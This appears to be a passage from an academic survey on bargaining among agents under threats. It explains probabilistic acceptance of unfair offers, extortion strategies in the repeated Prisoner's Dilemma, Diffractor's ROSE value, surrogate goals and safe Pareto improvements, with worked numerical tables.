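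Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), suggests that an agent can lose less by being willing to accept a bargain it considers unfair, but only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair bargain. In his example, both sides get 8 if they fail to agree. The agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the other side thinks it should get 13 and the agent 11. Accepting that split would reward others for having self-serving ideas of fairness. The agent can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have got 12 by agreeing to the equal split. Both then get less than they would under either idea of fairness, but more than 8.

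When no such compromise is available, an agent can get the same effect by randomizing whether it accepts. Suppose one agent proposes a division of 100, and the other can either accept it or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks 50 is fair but is offered 40, which would leave the proposer with 60. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average. If the responder accepts slightly less often, the proposer would have done better by offering 50.

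| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder's average | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | (always accept) | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 30 | 70 | 71% | 21 | 29 |
| 20 | 80 | 63% | 13 | 38 |
| 10 | 90 | 56% | 6 | 44 |

A responder who always refused offers below 50 would discourage unfair offers just as well, but all 100 would be lost whenever one came. Random acceptance saves, on average, most of the value when the disagreement is small, and more than half of it even when the offer is very unfair.

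People already behave a little like this. *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky edited, reports an experiment with $10 to divide, in which responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. At those rates, a proposer would average slightly more by offering $5 ($4.80) than by offering $4 ($4.74), and much less by offering $3 ($3.15). But responders rejected the lowest offers much more often than was necessary to discourage them, and so wasted more money than they would have by following the rule.

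The same reasoning applies to Alice's button. If Bob pays with probability p when threatened, Alice gains $1,000p − $500(1 − p) on average, so she does better to leave him alone if p is below one third. This is the earlier population threshold, applied to one person's chance of paying. If she threatens him anyway, paying just under a third of the time reduces his average loss to about $7,000, from the $10,000 he would lose by never paying. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier (1 for the driver who doesn't swerve, −1 for the one who does, and −10 each for a crash), a driver can swerve for a committed opponent just under 10 times in 11. The opponent then averages slightly less than the 0 they would get by not committing.

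The rule requires the target to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If Bob believes that pressing the button costs Alice $500 when it really costs her $50, paying a third of the time makes him a profitable target, because the safe limit is actually below 5%. Alice also has to know or guess his policy before it can discourage her.

The rule also assumes that a rejected proposer has no alternative. Yudkowsky warns that accepting a smaller deal on unfair terms does not discourage anyone who can get the same terms from someone else. Suppose a proposer whose offer of 40 is rejected can make the same offer to one more responder, who also accepts with probability 5/6. The chance that at least one accepts is 35/36, so the proposer averages about 58 instead of 50. In a large population, responders might have to reject unfair offers much more often, or find a way to stop proposers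 from trying again.

The rule doesn't define fairness, either. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has some idea of a fair result, and *Cooperative Oracles*, which generalizes his rule to several players, likewise starts from a set of outcomes that each player considers fair. Commenters on his post point out that an agent might shift its idea of fairness strategically, or threaten to. One commenter proposes that each side should get whatever the other considers its fair share, which would waste less. Another replies that an agent would then lose nothing by being unfair to the other side, so even slight malice would ruin the arrangement. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent loses more the further its demands move from fairness, but the rule achieves this by destroying some of the gains from trade.

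### Extortion in repeated games

So far the argument has relied on agents who reason about each other. Biologists and game theorists have also studied whether extortion survives when strategies simply spread if they do well. Most of this work uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, a player cooperates in a round by giving up 1 point so that the other player gains 3. Each player gets 2 points per round if both always cooperate and 0 if both always defect.

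William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can enforce an unequal division in this game, whatever the other does. For example, an extortioner might never cooperate after the other player defects, and cooperate 5/7 of the time after the other cooperates. The extortioner's average payoff is always twice the other player's. Someone who always cooperates against this strategy gets about 1.14 per round, while the extortioner gets about 2.29. Someone who always defects gets 0. The victim's best response is therefore to cooperate every time.

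According to Press and Dyson's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), a player who merely adapts to get higher payoffs does best by giving in to extortion. A player with a theory of mind, who understands what the extortioner is doing, can do better by holding out for a fairer division. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes an Ultimatum Game. Similarly, in the Mechanical Blackmail, agents pay if they take the blackmailer's behaviour as given and refuse if they consider how she would respond to their policy.

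Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, simulated populations whose members copy more successful players and occasionally try something new. Extortioners did well only in very small populations. With the numbers used in the simulations, the outcome changed above about 10 players, and in populations of more than 20, over 98% of players used something close to win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this strategy cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. Two such players each earn the full payoff of 2 per round, while two extortioners earn nothing from each other.

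Population size matters because nobody plays against themselves. Hilbe and colleagues give an example with a much greedier extortioner, who takes 100 times as much as its victim. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, it gets 1.13 per round and its opponent gets 0.01. In a very large population where 40% use win-stay, lose-shift, those players average 0.81 and the extortioners 0.45. In a population of five with the same proportions, each win-stay, lose-shift player meets one other of its kind and three extortioners. It averages 0.51, while the extortioners average 0.57. Extortioners never do worse than the player they are facing, and this matters much more in a small group than in a large one.

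Extortioners also helped cooperation spread in the larger populations. Where everyone defects, extortioners do no worse than the rest, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they are common, cooperators can start to spread, because extortioners reward cooperation to some extent and pure defectors never do. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) also reports that extortion does well in head-to-head contests but badly in large populations, where generous strategies that forgive defection replace it. Szolnoki and Perc (2014) moved the game to a spatial setting and found that two common models of how strategies spread gave the familiar outcomes.

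The results are less reassuring when extortioners and victims belong to separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (smaller organisms living in or on it). When both evolved at the same speed, everyone ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they gained at first, but the hosts then evolved to extort them and eventually got more than ten times as much. The faster population kept adapting to the slower one, so changing slowly worked like a commitment.

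These findings apply only partly to agents who never meet. An extortioner in the repeated game responds to what the other player did in the previous round, but distant agents do not play in rounds and cannot observe each other's moves. They also cannot copy strategies that succeed elsewhere. Evolution within a region could still shape its agents' attitudes to threats, but those attitudes would reflect local contests and might not suit dealings with distant agents.

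The harm is also milder in these games. A victim can guarantee themselves 0 by always defecting, so the extortioner can take most of the gains from cooperation but cannot push the victim below 0. Alice's button, by contrast, can take away everything Bob already has. The simulations are therefore better evidence about greedy bargaining than about threats to destroy.

Extortion fails in large populations mainly because extortioners keep meeting one another, and this reason may be missing at a distance too. Distant threateners who want only paperclips, and targets who hate suffering, would be more like hosts and symbionts, since the threateners need not be vulnerable to their own methods. The condition on the share of payers carries over more directly, because a threatener only has to estimate that share, which she can do without meeting anyone. But she cannot see a distant target refuse, so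 refusals protect others only if she can work out from general reasoning that agents of that kind would refuse.

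## Bargaining rules that give threats little weight

Under the CoCo value, acquiring option Z raises Bob's share by 99.5, although he never uses it and likes it slightly less than X. If agents divided their gains by a rule that ignored options like Z, nobody would profit from developing them or first have to decide which proposals count as threats. Diffractor set out the most developed proposal for such a rule in a series of forum posts in 2022.

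### A fallback that both sides would choose

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggests a fairly simple repair to the CoCo value, under which the surplus is split evenly but each side picks its fallback partly to hurt the other. The repair keeps the even split and makes the fallback a correlated equilibrium, in which players get instructions based on a shared random signal and none can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In Chicken, a coin toss could decide which driver swerves. Neither driver would gain by disobeying, because the one told to swerve would crash and the one told to go straight would only give up a win.

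If talks fail, both sides still want to carry out their parts of such a plan. In the example with X, Y and Z, Alice can do nothing except pay, so the plan is Bob's favourite option, X, which gives her 0 and him 41. If they then agree on Y and split the extra 39 evenly, Alice gets 19.5 and Bob gets 60.5. Adding Z makes no difference, because Bob would still rather fall back on X.

A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' without any shared signal, would also be a fallback that no player wants to abandon alone. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria partly because agents that can coordinate on a deal can presumably coordinate on a fallback too. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute, and easier to handle mathematically because any mixture of two of them is another.

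But a game can have many correlated equilibria. In Chicken, one of them has the same driver swerve every time. With the payoffs used earlier, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. No outcome has a total above 0, so there is no surplus to split, and the choice of fallback determines the outcome of the bargain. One reader suggests bargaining over the fallback as well, and repeating this until another round would not be worthwhile. But the reader only guesses that the range of possible fallbacks would narrow each time. With many players, it is also unclear what a group could get on its own, because that depends on whether the outsiders unite or fight one another.

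Splitting the surplus starting from Bob's favourite option also makes the result very sensitive to his tastes. If Z were worth 42 to him instead of 40, it would become his fallback, and an even split from there would give him 161 and leave Alice with −81. Nearly all of this change happens when Z becomes worth more to him than X, so Bob would have a strong reason to come to like Z slightly more, or to pretend that he does.

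### The ROSE value when Alice can only pay

The ROSE value avoids this jump. When Alice can only pay, it gives Bob the most he could get without her, and gives her the rest of the largest joint total:

Bob's share = his best payoff on his own

Alice's share = the largest joint total − Bob's best payoff on his own

Bob can get 41 on his own by choosing X, and the largest total is 80, so Bob gets 41 and Alice gets 39. He chooses Y, which is worth 20 to him, and she pays him 21, perhaps with a cent on top so that he prefers the deal to X.

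| Rule | X and Y only | Z added, worth 40 to Bob | Z added, worth 42 to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | Alice 19.5, Bob 60.5 | Alice −80, Bob 160 | Alice −81, Bob 161 |
| Even split from Bob's favourite option | Alice 19.5, Bob 60.5 | Alice 19.5, Bob 60.5 | Alice −81, Bob 161 |
| ROSE value | Alice 39, Bob 41 | Alice 39, Bob 41 | Alice 38, Bob 42 |

When Alice can only pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

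1. Each player gets at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does.
2. Adding an option that only duplicates existing ones, or a random mixture of them, changes nothing.
3. The players achieve the largest possible total.
4. Extra options never hurt Bob.
5. Giving Bob a free way to destroy utility, whether Alice's or his own, changes nothing.

The proof starts from a different game and turns it into the original one. In that different game, Bob can choose only Y or a new option, R, which gives Alice 39 and himself 41. Bob can therefore guarantee himself 41, and Alice gets at least 39 whichever option he chooses. These guarantees add up to 80, the largest possible total, so the shares must be exactly 39 and 41.

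If Bob gains the power to destroy any amount of his own or Alice's utility, with no further loss to himself, the shares stay the same by axiom 5. Suppose he then gains options X and Z. He could already produce the result of X by choosing R and destroying 39 of Alice's utility, and the result of Z by choosing R and destroying 239 of hers and 1 of his own. Both options are therefore duplicates, so by axiom 2 they don't change the shares.

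The last step removes R and the power to destroy, which leaves Bob with only X, Y and Z, as in the original game. Losing options cannot help Bob, so he gets at most 41. He can still guarantee himself 41 by choosing X, so he gets exactly 41. Y still produces a total of 80, so Alice gets 39.

The CoCo value satisfies every axiom here except the one about destroying utility. The even split from Bob's favourite option fails axiom 4. If Bob started with options X and Y and then gained one worth 38 to Alice and 42 to himself, the new option would become his fallback and leave no surplus to split, so his share would fall from 60.5 to 42. Diffractor rejects the general axiom that extra options never hurt a player, but that axiom is easier to accept for Bob here, because Alice has no move that exploits his extra options.

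The rule can be harsh in ordinary trade. Suppose Bob is a baker with a fresh loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. Throwing it away earns him nothing, so the rule gives him perhaps an extra cent at most, even if Alice values the loaf at $5. He could protect himself by agreeing on a price before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, his best payoff on his own comes from not baking, so Alice would have to pay about $1.01. If she had only an even chance of wanting bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she did. This is harder to arrange if she might want the bread either badly or only slightly, since in each case she would prefer to have paid more of the cost in the other.

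The result therefore depends on when bargaining starts. An updateless Alice might pay the price she would have agreed to before Bob baked the bread, even if she first met him afterwards. But agents would then have to agree on what their earlier selves would have negotiated.

### When both players have choices

If Alice can also act, the rule imagines two versions of the game, one in which she commits to a move first and one in which Bob does. Suppose Alice moves first. Left to himself, Bob would reply with whatever he liked best. She can instead pay him just enough to choose the reply that produces the largest total. The surplus she extracts is

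the largest total available after her move − what Bob would get from his favourite reply.

She chooses the move for which this amount is largest. Call that amount A, and call the corresponding amount B when Bob moves first. The general formula for two players is then

Alice's ROSE value = half the largest joint total + half of (A − B)

Bob's ROSE value = half the largest joint total + half of (B − A).

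This has the same form as the CoCo value, but it compares how much surplus each side could extract instead of how far each could get ahead of the other.

The earlier example of the two hot-dog sellers shows how this works. One makes $1 per hot dog and the other makes $2, and each can go to a beach with 100 customers or an airport with 40. If the less profitable seller commits to the beach first, her rival would also go there, because he would make $100 at the beach and $80 at the airport. She can pay him $20 to take the airport instead and keep $80 of her own $100. If he commits to the beach first, she would also go there, because she would make $50 at the beach and $40 at the airport. He can pay her $10 to take the airport instead and keep $190 of his $200.

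Their largest joint total is $240, so the formula gives her $120 + ($80 − $190)/2, or $65, and him $175. Under the CoCo value, she would get $95 and he would get $145. The two rules can therefore divide the gains quite differently even when nobody makes a threat, which may make the ROSE value less attractive to people who find an even split of the surplus natural.

The rule can also be seen as an even split of the gains over an unusual fallback. When the less profitable seller moves first, she keeps $80 of the $240 and leaves her rival $160. When he moves first, he leaves her $50. Suppose each refuses to let the other get more than these amounts, using the method in *Probabilistic Negotiation* of accepting unfair splits just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. She then ends up with $50 and he with $160, which is $30 short of the largest possible total. Splitting that $30 evenly gives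 her $65 and him $175, as before.

Two assumptions keep threats out of this calculation. The player who moves second always chooses the reply that suits it best, unless the other player pays it to do something else, and it cannot commit beforehand to punishing moves it dislikes. If it could, the first player could respond by committing to ignore that policy, and so on without end.

The second player also sees the probabilities the first has chosen, but not the result of any randomizing. Suppose Alice wins 1 from Bob if their pennies match and loses 1 to him if they don't, but can instead pass and take a certain 0.5 from him. If she moved first, she would pass and get 0.5. If she moved second and could see Bob's coin, she would get 1. Averaging the two results would give her 0.75 and Bob −0.75, although he can hold his average loss to 0.5 by tossing his coin fairly if she can't see how it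 lands. If she sees only the probabilities, she gets 0.5 whether she moves first or second.

Diffractor's uniqueness proof originally covered only the case in which Alice can do nothing but pay. A later note reports a similar proof for two players with real choices, but says the proof's axioms are not obvious enough to be entirely satisfying.

### The threat-resistance theorem and its limits

Suppose players receive buttons that destroy other players' utility. Pressing a button doesn't lower the player's own utility, and a player can do it alongside any other move. Diffractor proves that adding these buttons doesn't change the ROSE values, however much utility the buttons can destroy, as long as the amount is finite. This holds even if one player has a devastating button and another has none.

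The hot-dog sellers show why this works. Suppose the less profitable seller can destroy $100 of her rival's money wherever he goes. If she does, his best reply earns him $100 less, but the largest total also falls by $100. She can extract the difference between the two, which is still $80.

In the earlier example of the button that costs Alice $500 to press, the ROSE value gives her nothing for having the button, because she does best on her own by not pressing it. The CoCo value gives her $4,750.

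The ROSE value still pays people who really want to do harm. If a man would get $100 worth of pleasure from blowing up a $10,000 car, he gets $100 for sparing it, compared with $5,050 under the CoCo value. People therefore still have an incentive to acquire or fake such tastes.

The theorem covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the target chooses. A threatener can still profit from a conditional threat, which spares the target if it complies. Suppose the less profitable seller can arrange for her rival to make nothing at the beach, without affecting what he makes at the airport. If she moves first and takes the beach, he now does best by going to the airport, where he makes $80. She no longer has to pay him to go there, so she gets $100 instead of $80. Averaged over the two versions of the game, she gains $10.

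| What the sellers can do | CoCo value (less profitable seller, rival) | ROSE value (less profitable seller, rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Only sell hot dogs | $95, $145 | $65, $175 |
| She can destroy $100 of his money wherever he goes | $145, $95 | $65, $175 |
| She can ruin his sales only at the beach | $130, $110 | $75, $165 |
| Each can ruin the other's sales only at the beach | $110, $130 | $70, $170 |

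Making the sabotage worse would not help her. Even if it cost her rival $1 million to go to the beach, he would still do best by going to the airport, and she would still gain only $10. The ROSE value rewards conditional threats in proportion to how much they benefit the threatener, not how much harm they could do. However many such threats a player acquires, its ROSE value cannot exceed the highest payoff it could have received in the game without payments, which is $100 for the less profitable seller.

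If both sides can make every useful conditional threat, whoever moves first gets its favourite outcome, and the other keeps whatever surplus remains. The result is then at least as good for both as tossing a coin to choose between their favourite outcomes. Each side would still have reason to develop threats, but no reason to make them more severe than needed to change the target's choice.

### A bomb in the house

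The obvious way to extend the rule to many players is to follow Harsanyi's theory but use the ROSE value instead of the CoCo value to settle the contest between each coalition and everyone else. Splitting the total among the players according to the Shapley value can then give a player less than its maximin value, so that player would do better by leaving.

Suppose several people share a house with a bomb that will destroy everything unless somebody pays it $1. We can model the bomb as a player. If it explodes, every player gets 0. If it doesn't, the bomb gets −1 and the others get much more. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it will settle only if the others pay it at least $1.

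The Shapley value depends on how much a coalition gains when the bomb joins. If there are people on both sides, neither side wants the bomb to explode, so whichever side includes it bears the cost of $1. A coalition that the bomb joins therefore becomes $1 worse off. Only when the bomb joins first or last does it add 0 instead of −1. If there are n people, it can join in n + 1 equally likely positions, so its Shapley value is

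−(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This is −0.5 with three people in the house and −0.98 with 99. The bomb would do better by exploding, so everyone loses everything for lack of a dollar.

The repair abandons the idea of two opposing coalitions and puts the players in a random order instead. The last player would do whatever suited it best. The player before it foresees this and pays it just enough to help, and each earlier player takes account of the payments that those after it would make. Later players can then propose something better for the group, as long as the earlier ones still get what they could have claimed. For a given order, the player in position b gets

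the most that the first b players can extract together − the most that the first b − 1 can extract together.

A player's ROSE value is the average over all possible orders. The name is short for "random-order surplus extraction".

Every player now gets at least its maximin value, and the shares still add up to the largest total. The threat-resistance theorem holds for any number of players. No player can get more than the highest payoff it could reach without payments, so the bomb gets exactly 0. Somebody gives it $1, and the house survives.

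That upper limit can seem unfair to people who help others. A doctor who could save a thousand lives without losing anything herself, but whose only possible gain was payment, would get nothing. The limit prevents her from charging a fortune for a routine rescue, but it also leaves her ability to save people unrewarded.

Calculating the values for a large group would be difficult. Ten players can line up in more than 3.6 million orders, and finding each player's share in even one order means solving several nested decision problems. Averaging over a random sample of orders would help, but Diffractor leaves open whether the nested problems for each order can be solved efficiently.

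### Parties without a common currency

Groups with different moral views may have no common unit for measuring gains, but they can convert one party's gains into another's using Harsanyi's local exchange rates. A ROSE point is a point on the Pareto frontier where each party already has the share calculated at the local rate.

When two parties choose among possible deals, each party's best case is the most it could get without driving the other to walk away. At a ROSE point, both give up equal amounts compared with their best cases, measured at the local exchange rate. Nash's solution instead gives them equal gains over the disagreement point. The two solutions often agree. For example, if a seller values an item at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, both set the price at $9.

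The rules differ more when one side can make failure worse for the other. The next table uses the deals between Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, who can choose between neighbouring deals by lottery. The ecologists always get 50 if talks fail.

| Welfarists' value if talks fail | Nash's solution (ecologists, welfarists) | ROSE points (ecologists, welfarists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60, 60 | 59, 61 or 60, 60 or 61, 58 |
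| 0 | 79, 36 | 77, 38 or 80, 35 or 81, 33 |
| −1,000 | 100, 0 | 77, 38 or 80, 35 or 81, 33 |

Lowering the welfarists' fallback from 50 to 0 helps the ecologists under both rules. A worse disagreement point works like a conditional threat, because it harms a party only if that party refuses to settle. The welfarists no longer gain by rejecting deals worth between 0 and 50 to them. Lowering their fallback further, to −1,000, doesn't change the ROSE points, because the welfarists already prefer any deal in the earlier table to no deal. Under Nash's solution, the same change would lead them to give the ecologists everything.

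Every ROSE point is at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose any deal the loser would accept. In the last row, the coin toss would give the welfarists about 33 on average, while Nash's solution gives them nothing.

Ray and Vohra cite a 1989 paper by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton on a related question, which is how a bargainer's option to leave for an offer elsewhere affects the split. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and one of them could leave and get $30. On one view, she gets $30 plus half of the remaining $70, for a total of $65. On the other view, the $30 shouldn't affect the result, because her threat to leave is not credible if an even split would already give her $50. The 1989 paper supports the second view with theory and experiments. In Ray and Vohra's own model, a threat is only what a group could obtain by itself, so the model does not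 cover threats to harm others.

The table also shows that there can be several ROSE points, in which case the parties must choose one. Diffractor would prefer that they bargain again over the choice. If all the ROSE points are fairly good for both sides, each can promise the other at least what it would get at its worst ROSE point, which leaves less at stake in the next round. In the first row of the table, they would be arguing over only about two units each. Diffractor has not proved that repeating this works, or settled what the fallbacks should be with more than two players. A stubborn party could also threaten to wreck everything over the last small difference. Diffractor replies that others can at least make sure it gains nothing by doing so.

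It is also unproved that every game without a common currency has a ROSE solution. A general theorem guarantees a solution for some other rules, including the CoCo value, but the ROSE value fails one of its conditions. When the exchange rates give a player's interests zero weight, the theorem requires that the player still be due a positive share for being able to do others small favours. The ROSE value compensates the player only for what they lose by doing those favours, and at such exchange rates that loss counts as zero. Diffractor hopes that a more refined argument will work.

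### A defence of counting threats

In a comment on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the researcher Abram Demski defends policies of carrying out threats. He applies the same reasoning to Diffractor's example from Chicken. He argues that a driver with a steering wheel can also adopt a policy of going straight if bargaining fails, so it is not absurd to give that driver as much as one without a wheel.

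Demski also points out that a fallback based on Nash equilibrium would encourage agents to change their preferences before bargaining, so that the equilibrium is more favourable to them. He doesn't think this argument is very strong, because as far as he knows the CoCo approach doesn't reward honest reporting of preferences either. The same worry applies to the ROSE value, which takes the agents' preferences as given.

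His own proposal bases the disagreement point on what really happens when talks fail. Agents would then be more willing to accept the rule, since it would always offer them at least as much as they would get without a deal. Successful talks don't show what would have happened if they had failed, so he suggests assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the results people observe when they do. But this could reward agents for occasionally carrying out their threats, because each threat carried out would make the observed result of failure worse for the target and improve the threatener's future bargains.

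As with policies of refusing to give in, much depends on which side adapts to the other. The ROSE value assumes that targets can refuse to reward threats, while the CoCo value assumes that threateners can force them to give in. Neither theory shows which side would manage to commit itself.

### Would strangers choose the same rule?

A bargaining rule prevents conflict only if both sides use it or use rules with similar results. Suppose Bob follows the CoCo value and demands 160, while Alice follows the ROSE value and offers 41. If neither concedes and Bob has not bound himself to Z, he will choose X. He still gets 41, but Alice gets 0 instead of 39. If he has bound himself to Z, he gets 40 and Alice gets −200.

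Agents might converge on a rule because it follows from principles that any sensible agent would accept. By that standard, the CoCo value currently has a stronger case than the ROSE value. It has a uniqueness theorem for all two-player games with payments, and several theorists derived it in different ways. The ROSE value is much newer, and its simplest uniqueness proof applies only when one player can do nothing except pay. Agents might also reject its axiom about destroying utility, which seems reasonable to potential targets but would leave anyone who already has a powerful weapon worse off.

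Agents who had not yet learned whether they would be threateners or targets might be easier to persuade, since they would all benefit from not developing weapons for use in negotiations. But they might find another rule with the same advantage. For example, the even split from a correlated equilibrium also doesn't depend on Z, but it gives Alice 19.5 instead of 39.

Diffractor does not claim that the ROSE value is the final answer, and would like to see it derived from simpler assumptions about how agents behave. Another open question is how to extend it to games in which players have private information. The CoCo value has such an extension, in which no player would prefer to know less. Without a similar extension, the ROSE value cannot be used to divide gains when a threatener is unsure how much harm the target would suffer. That uncertainty is one of the main reasons threats get carried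 out.

In a later comment, Diffractor reports finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, after an earlier candidate turned out not to, and adds that a lot of work remains. ProgramCrafter (2024), in *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, sketches two variations on the ROSE value. The first would average over sequences in which a player can act several times, instead of over simple orders. This requires weighting the sequences, and ProgramCrafter does not know which weights would be natural. The second would allow for losses when players transfer utility.

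## Redirecting threats to harmless targets

Refusing threats, or using a bargaining rule that gives them little weight, deters threats by making them unprofitable. Neither prevents the harm if a threatener misjudges her target and commits to a threat anyway. Surrogate goals address that case. A surrogate goal is a harmless outcome that an agent adopts as something to avoid, so that threateners aim at it instead of what the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it in a 2017 post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

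In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes a woman whom an extorter might threaten to kill. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. The extorter can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

### The same threat without the harm

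Suppose Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob leaves the decision to a representative, who pays 60% of the time. Bob then gets the representative to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money as being just as bad as her pressing the button.

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
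| Chance that the representative pays | 60% | 60% |
| Alice's average gain | $400 | $400 |
| Bob's average loss | $4,600 | $600 |
| Average value destroyed | $4,200 | $200 |

Alice does equally well either way, so she has no reason to insist on the button or to give it up. Bob can give her a reason to give it up by making the harmless threat slightly cheaper. If she had to burn only $490, her average gain would rise to $404.

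The method also helps when only the target knows how much he would lose. In the earlier example, where the harm was anywhere from 0 to 100, suppose each target's representative minds the surrogate exactly as much as the target minds the harm. The threatener still demands 45 and gains as much as before, but the target's average loss falls from 34.88 to 24.75.

Making executed threats harmless could matter a great deal for groups bargaining over the future. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, a future in which executed threats take up 1% of resources is worse than extinction. If those threats only wasted the resources, the future would be worth 99% as much as one without executed threats.

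Bob still loses the money his representative hands over. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't prevent this loss or stop malicious agents from gaining power through extortion.

A surrogate goal also wouldn't deflect someone who wants to do the harm for its own sake. For example, someone who enjoys blowing up cars gets nothing from burning banknotes instead.

### What has to hold

Alice has to believe that Bob's representative really minds the surrogate. Persuading her is awkward because an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it. Nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about, so Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it. With AI systems, the threatener might be able to check the goal by running a faithful simulation of the system, or developers could build the goal in from the start. If Alice remains unconvinced, she threatens to press the button as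 before, and Bob is no worse off than without the surrogate goal.

The harmless threat must also be about as hard for Alice to carry out as the harmful one. If it is harder, she sticks with the button. If it is much easier, threatening Bob becomes more attractive. Making a platinum sphere might be easier than murder because murder is illegal, and advances in mining could make the sphere even easier to produce. Baumann recommends choosing a surrogate so that the harmless threat becomes harder or easier to carry out whenever the original threat does.

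Matching the costs is harder when only the threatener knows them. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Suppose half of all possible threateners would lose $300 by pressing a button like Alice's and the other half would lose $500, perhaps because they have better reputations to protect. The representative pays $1,000 a quarter of the time, so threats are profitable only for those who would lose less than about $333. If burning money as a surrogate costs every threatener $400, nothing changes. If it costs them $290, the first half switch to it, but the second half start making threats too. Bob then faces twice as many threats, but each costs him $250 on average instead of $7,750. He is better off overall, but someone threatened with a milder harm might not be.

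The representative should concede as often as it did before. Conceding more often invites extortion, while conceding less often makes Alice worse off. Baumann worries that threateners might punish Bob to discourage him from adopting a policy of conceding less. They would have to target what he originally cared about, because he would not yet care about the surrogate when deciding whether to adopt it.

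Finally, the new goal should not distort the agent's other choices. For example, an agent that hates the burning of money might spend its time campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Baumann chose the sphere because such objects are very rare, so the agent can usually ignore them. A goal that took effect only when somebody made a threat would be more elegant, but the agent would need to distinguish threats from offers, which is hard to do reliably.

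Even if all this holds, Alice might threaten both targets at once to increase the pressure. A surrogate goal of preventing murder would be useless, since a death threat threatens both the old goal and the new one. Baumann thinks a surrogate that comes in degrees would help, because a threatener could raise the stakes by making a bigger sphere.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that once the agent really cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal, or to delete the first. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of responding to threats about spheres as if it cared about spheres.

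### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves every party at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. In their model, people ("principals") have representatives play a game for them and cannot predict how they will play it. The principals may be unable to agree on a compromise because they don't know what they would get without one, but they can agree to give their representatives a different game.

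The model assumes that representatives never choose an action if another would be better for them whatever the other side does, and that they ignore such inferior actions on the other side too. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. In the formal version in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), if two games contain no such inferior actions and differ only in their labels and in the scale of each player's payoffs, the outcome of one corresponds to the outcome of the other. A new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the old one if every possible outcome of the old game corresponds to an outcome of the new game that is at least as good for everyone, and at least one of these is strictly better for somebody.

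*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each driver can dare or swerve, and the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession. The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

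| Slips (first driver, second driver) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

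Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the structure of the game, so each driver should expect the other to choose as before. For instance, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six in both games, but the average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83.

The agreement keeps some real crashes because making conflict less harmful can backfire if it also makes people more willing to risk it. If the drivers raised the payoff when both dare from −2 to 0 and changed nothing else, each would dare one time in four, and their average payoff would fall to 3.75.

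Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how an outsider could help the drivers avoid crashing altogether. The drivers could always choose the option with the largest total payoff, 8, and promise to pay the outsider enough to reduce their payoffs to what their slips would have given them in the original game. They would then pay 26 in total after two dares and 2 after any other pair of slips. If each driver independently dares one time in six, these payments average about 2.67, so an outsider who shared that estimate would pay them up to that much in advance for the promise. The drivers still have as much to lose from two dares, but their average total rises from 5.33 to nearly 8. Such schemes exist for almost any game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing extra commitments, particularly payments between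 players, made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and larger.

### When each side has its own reason to agree

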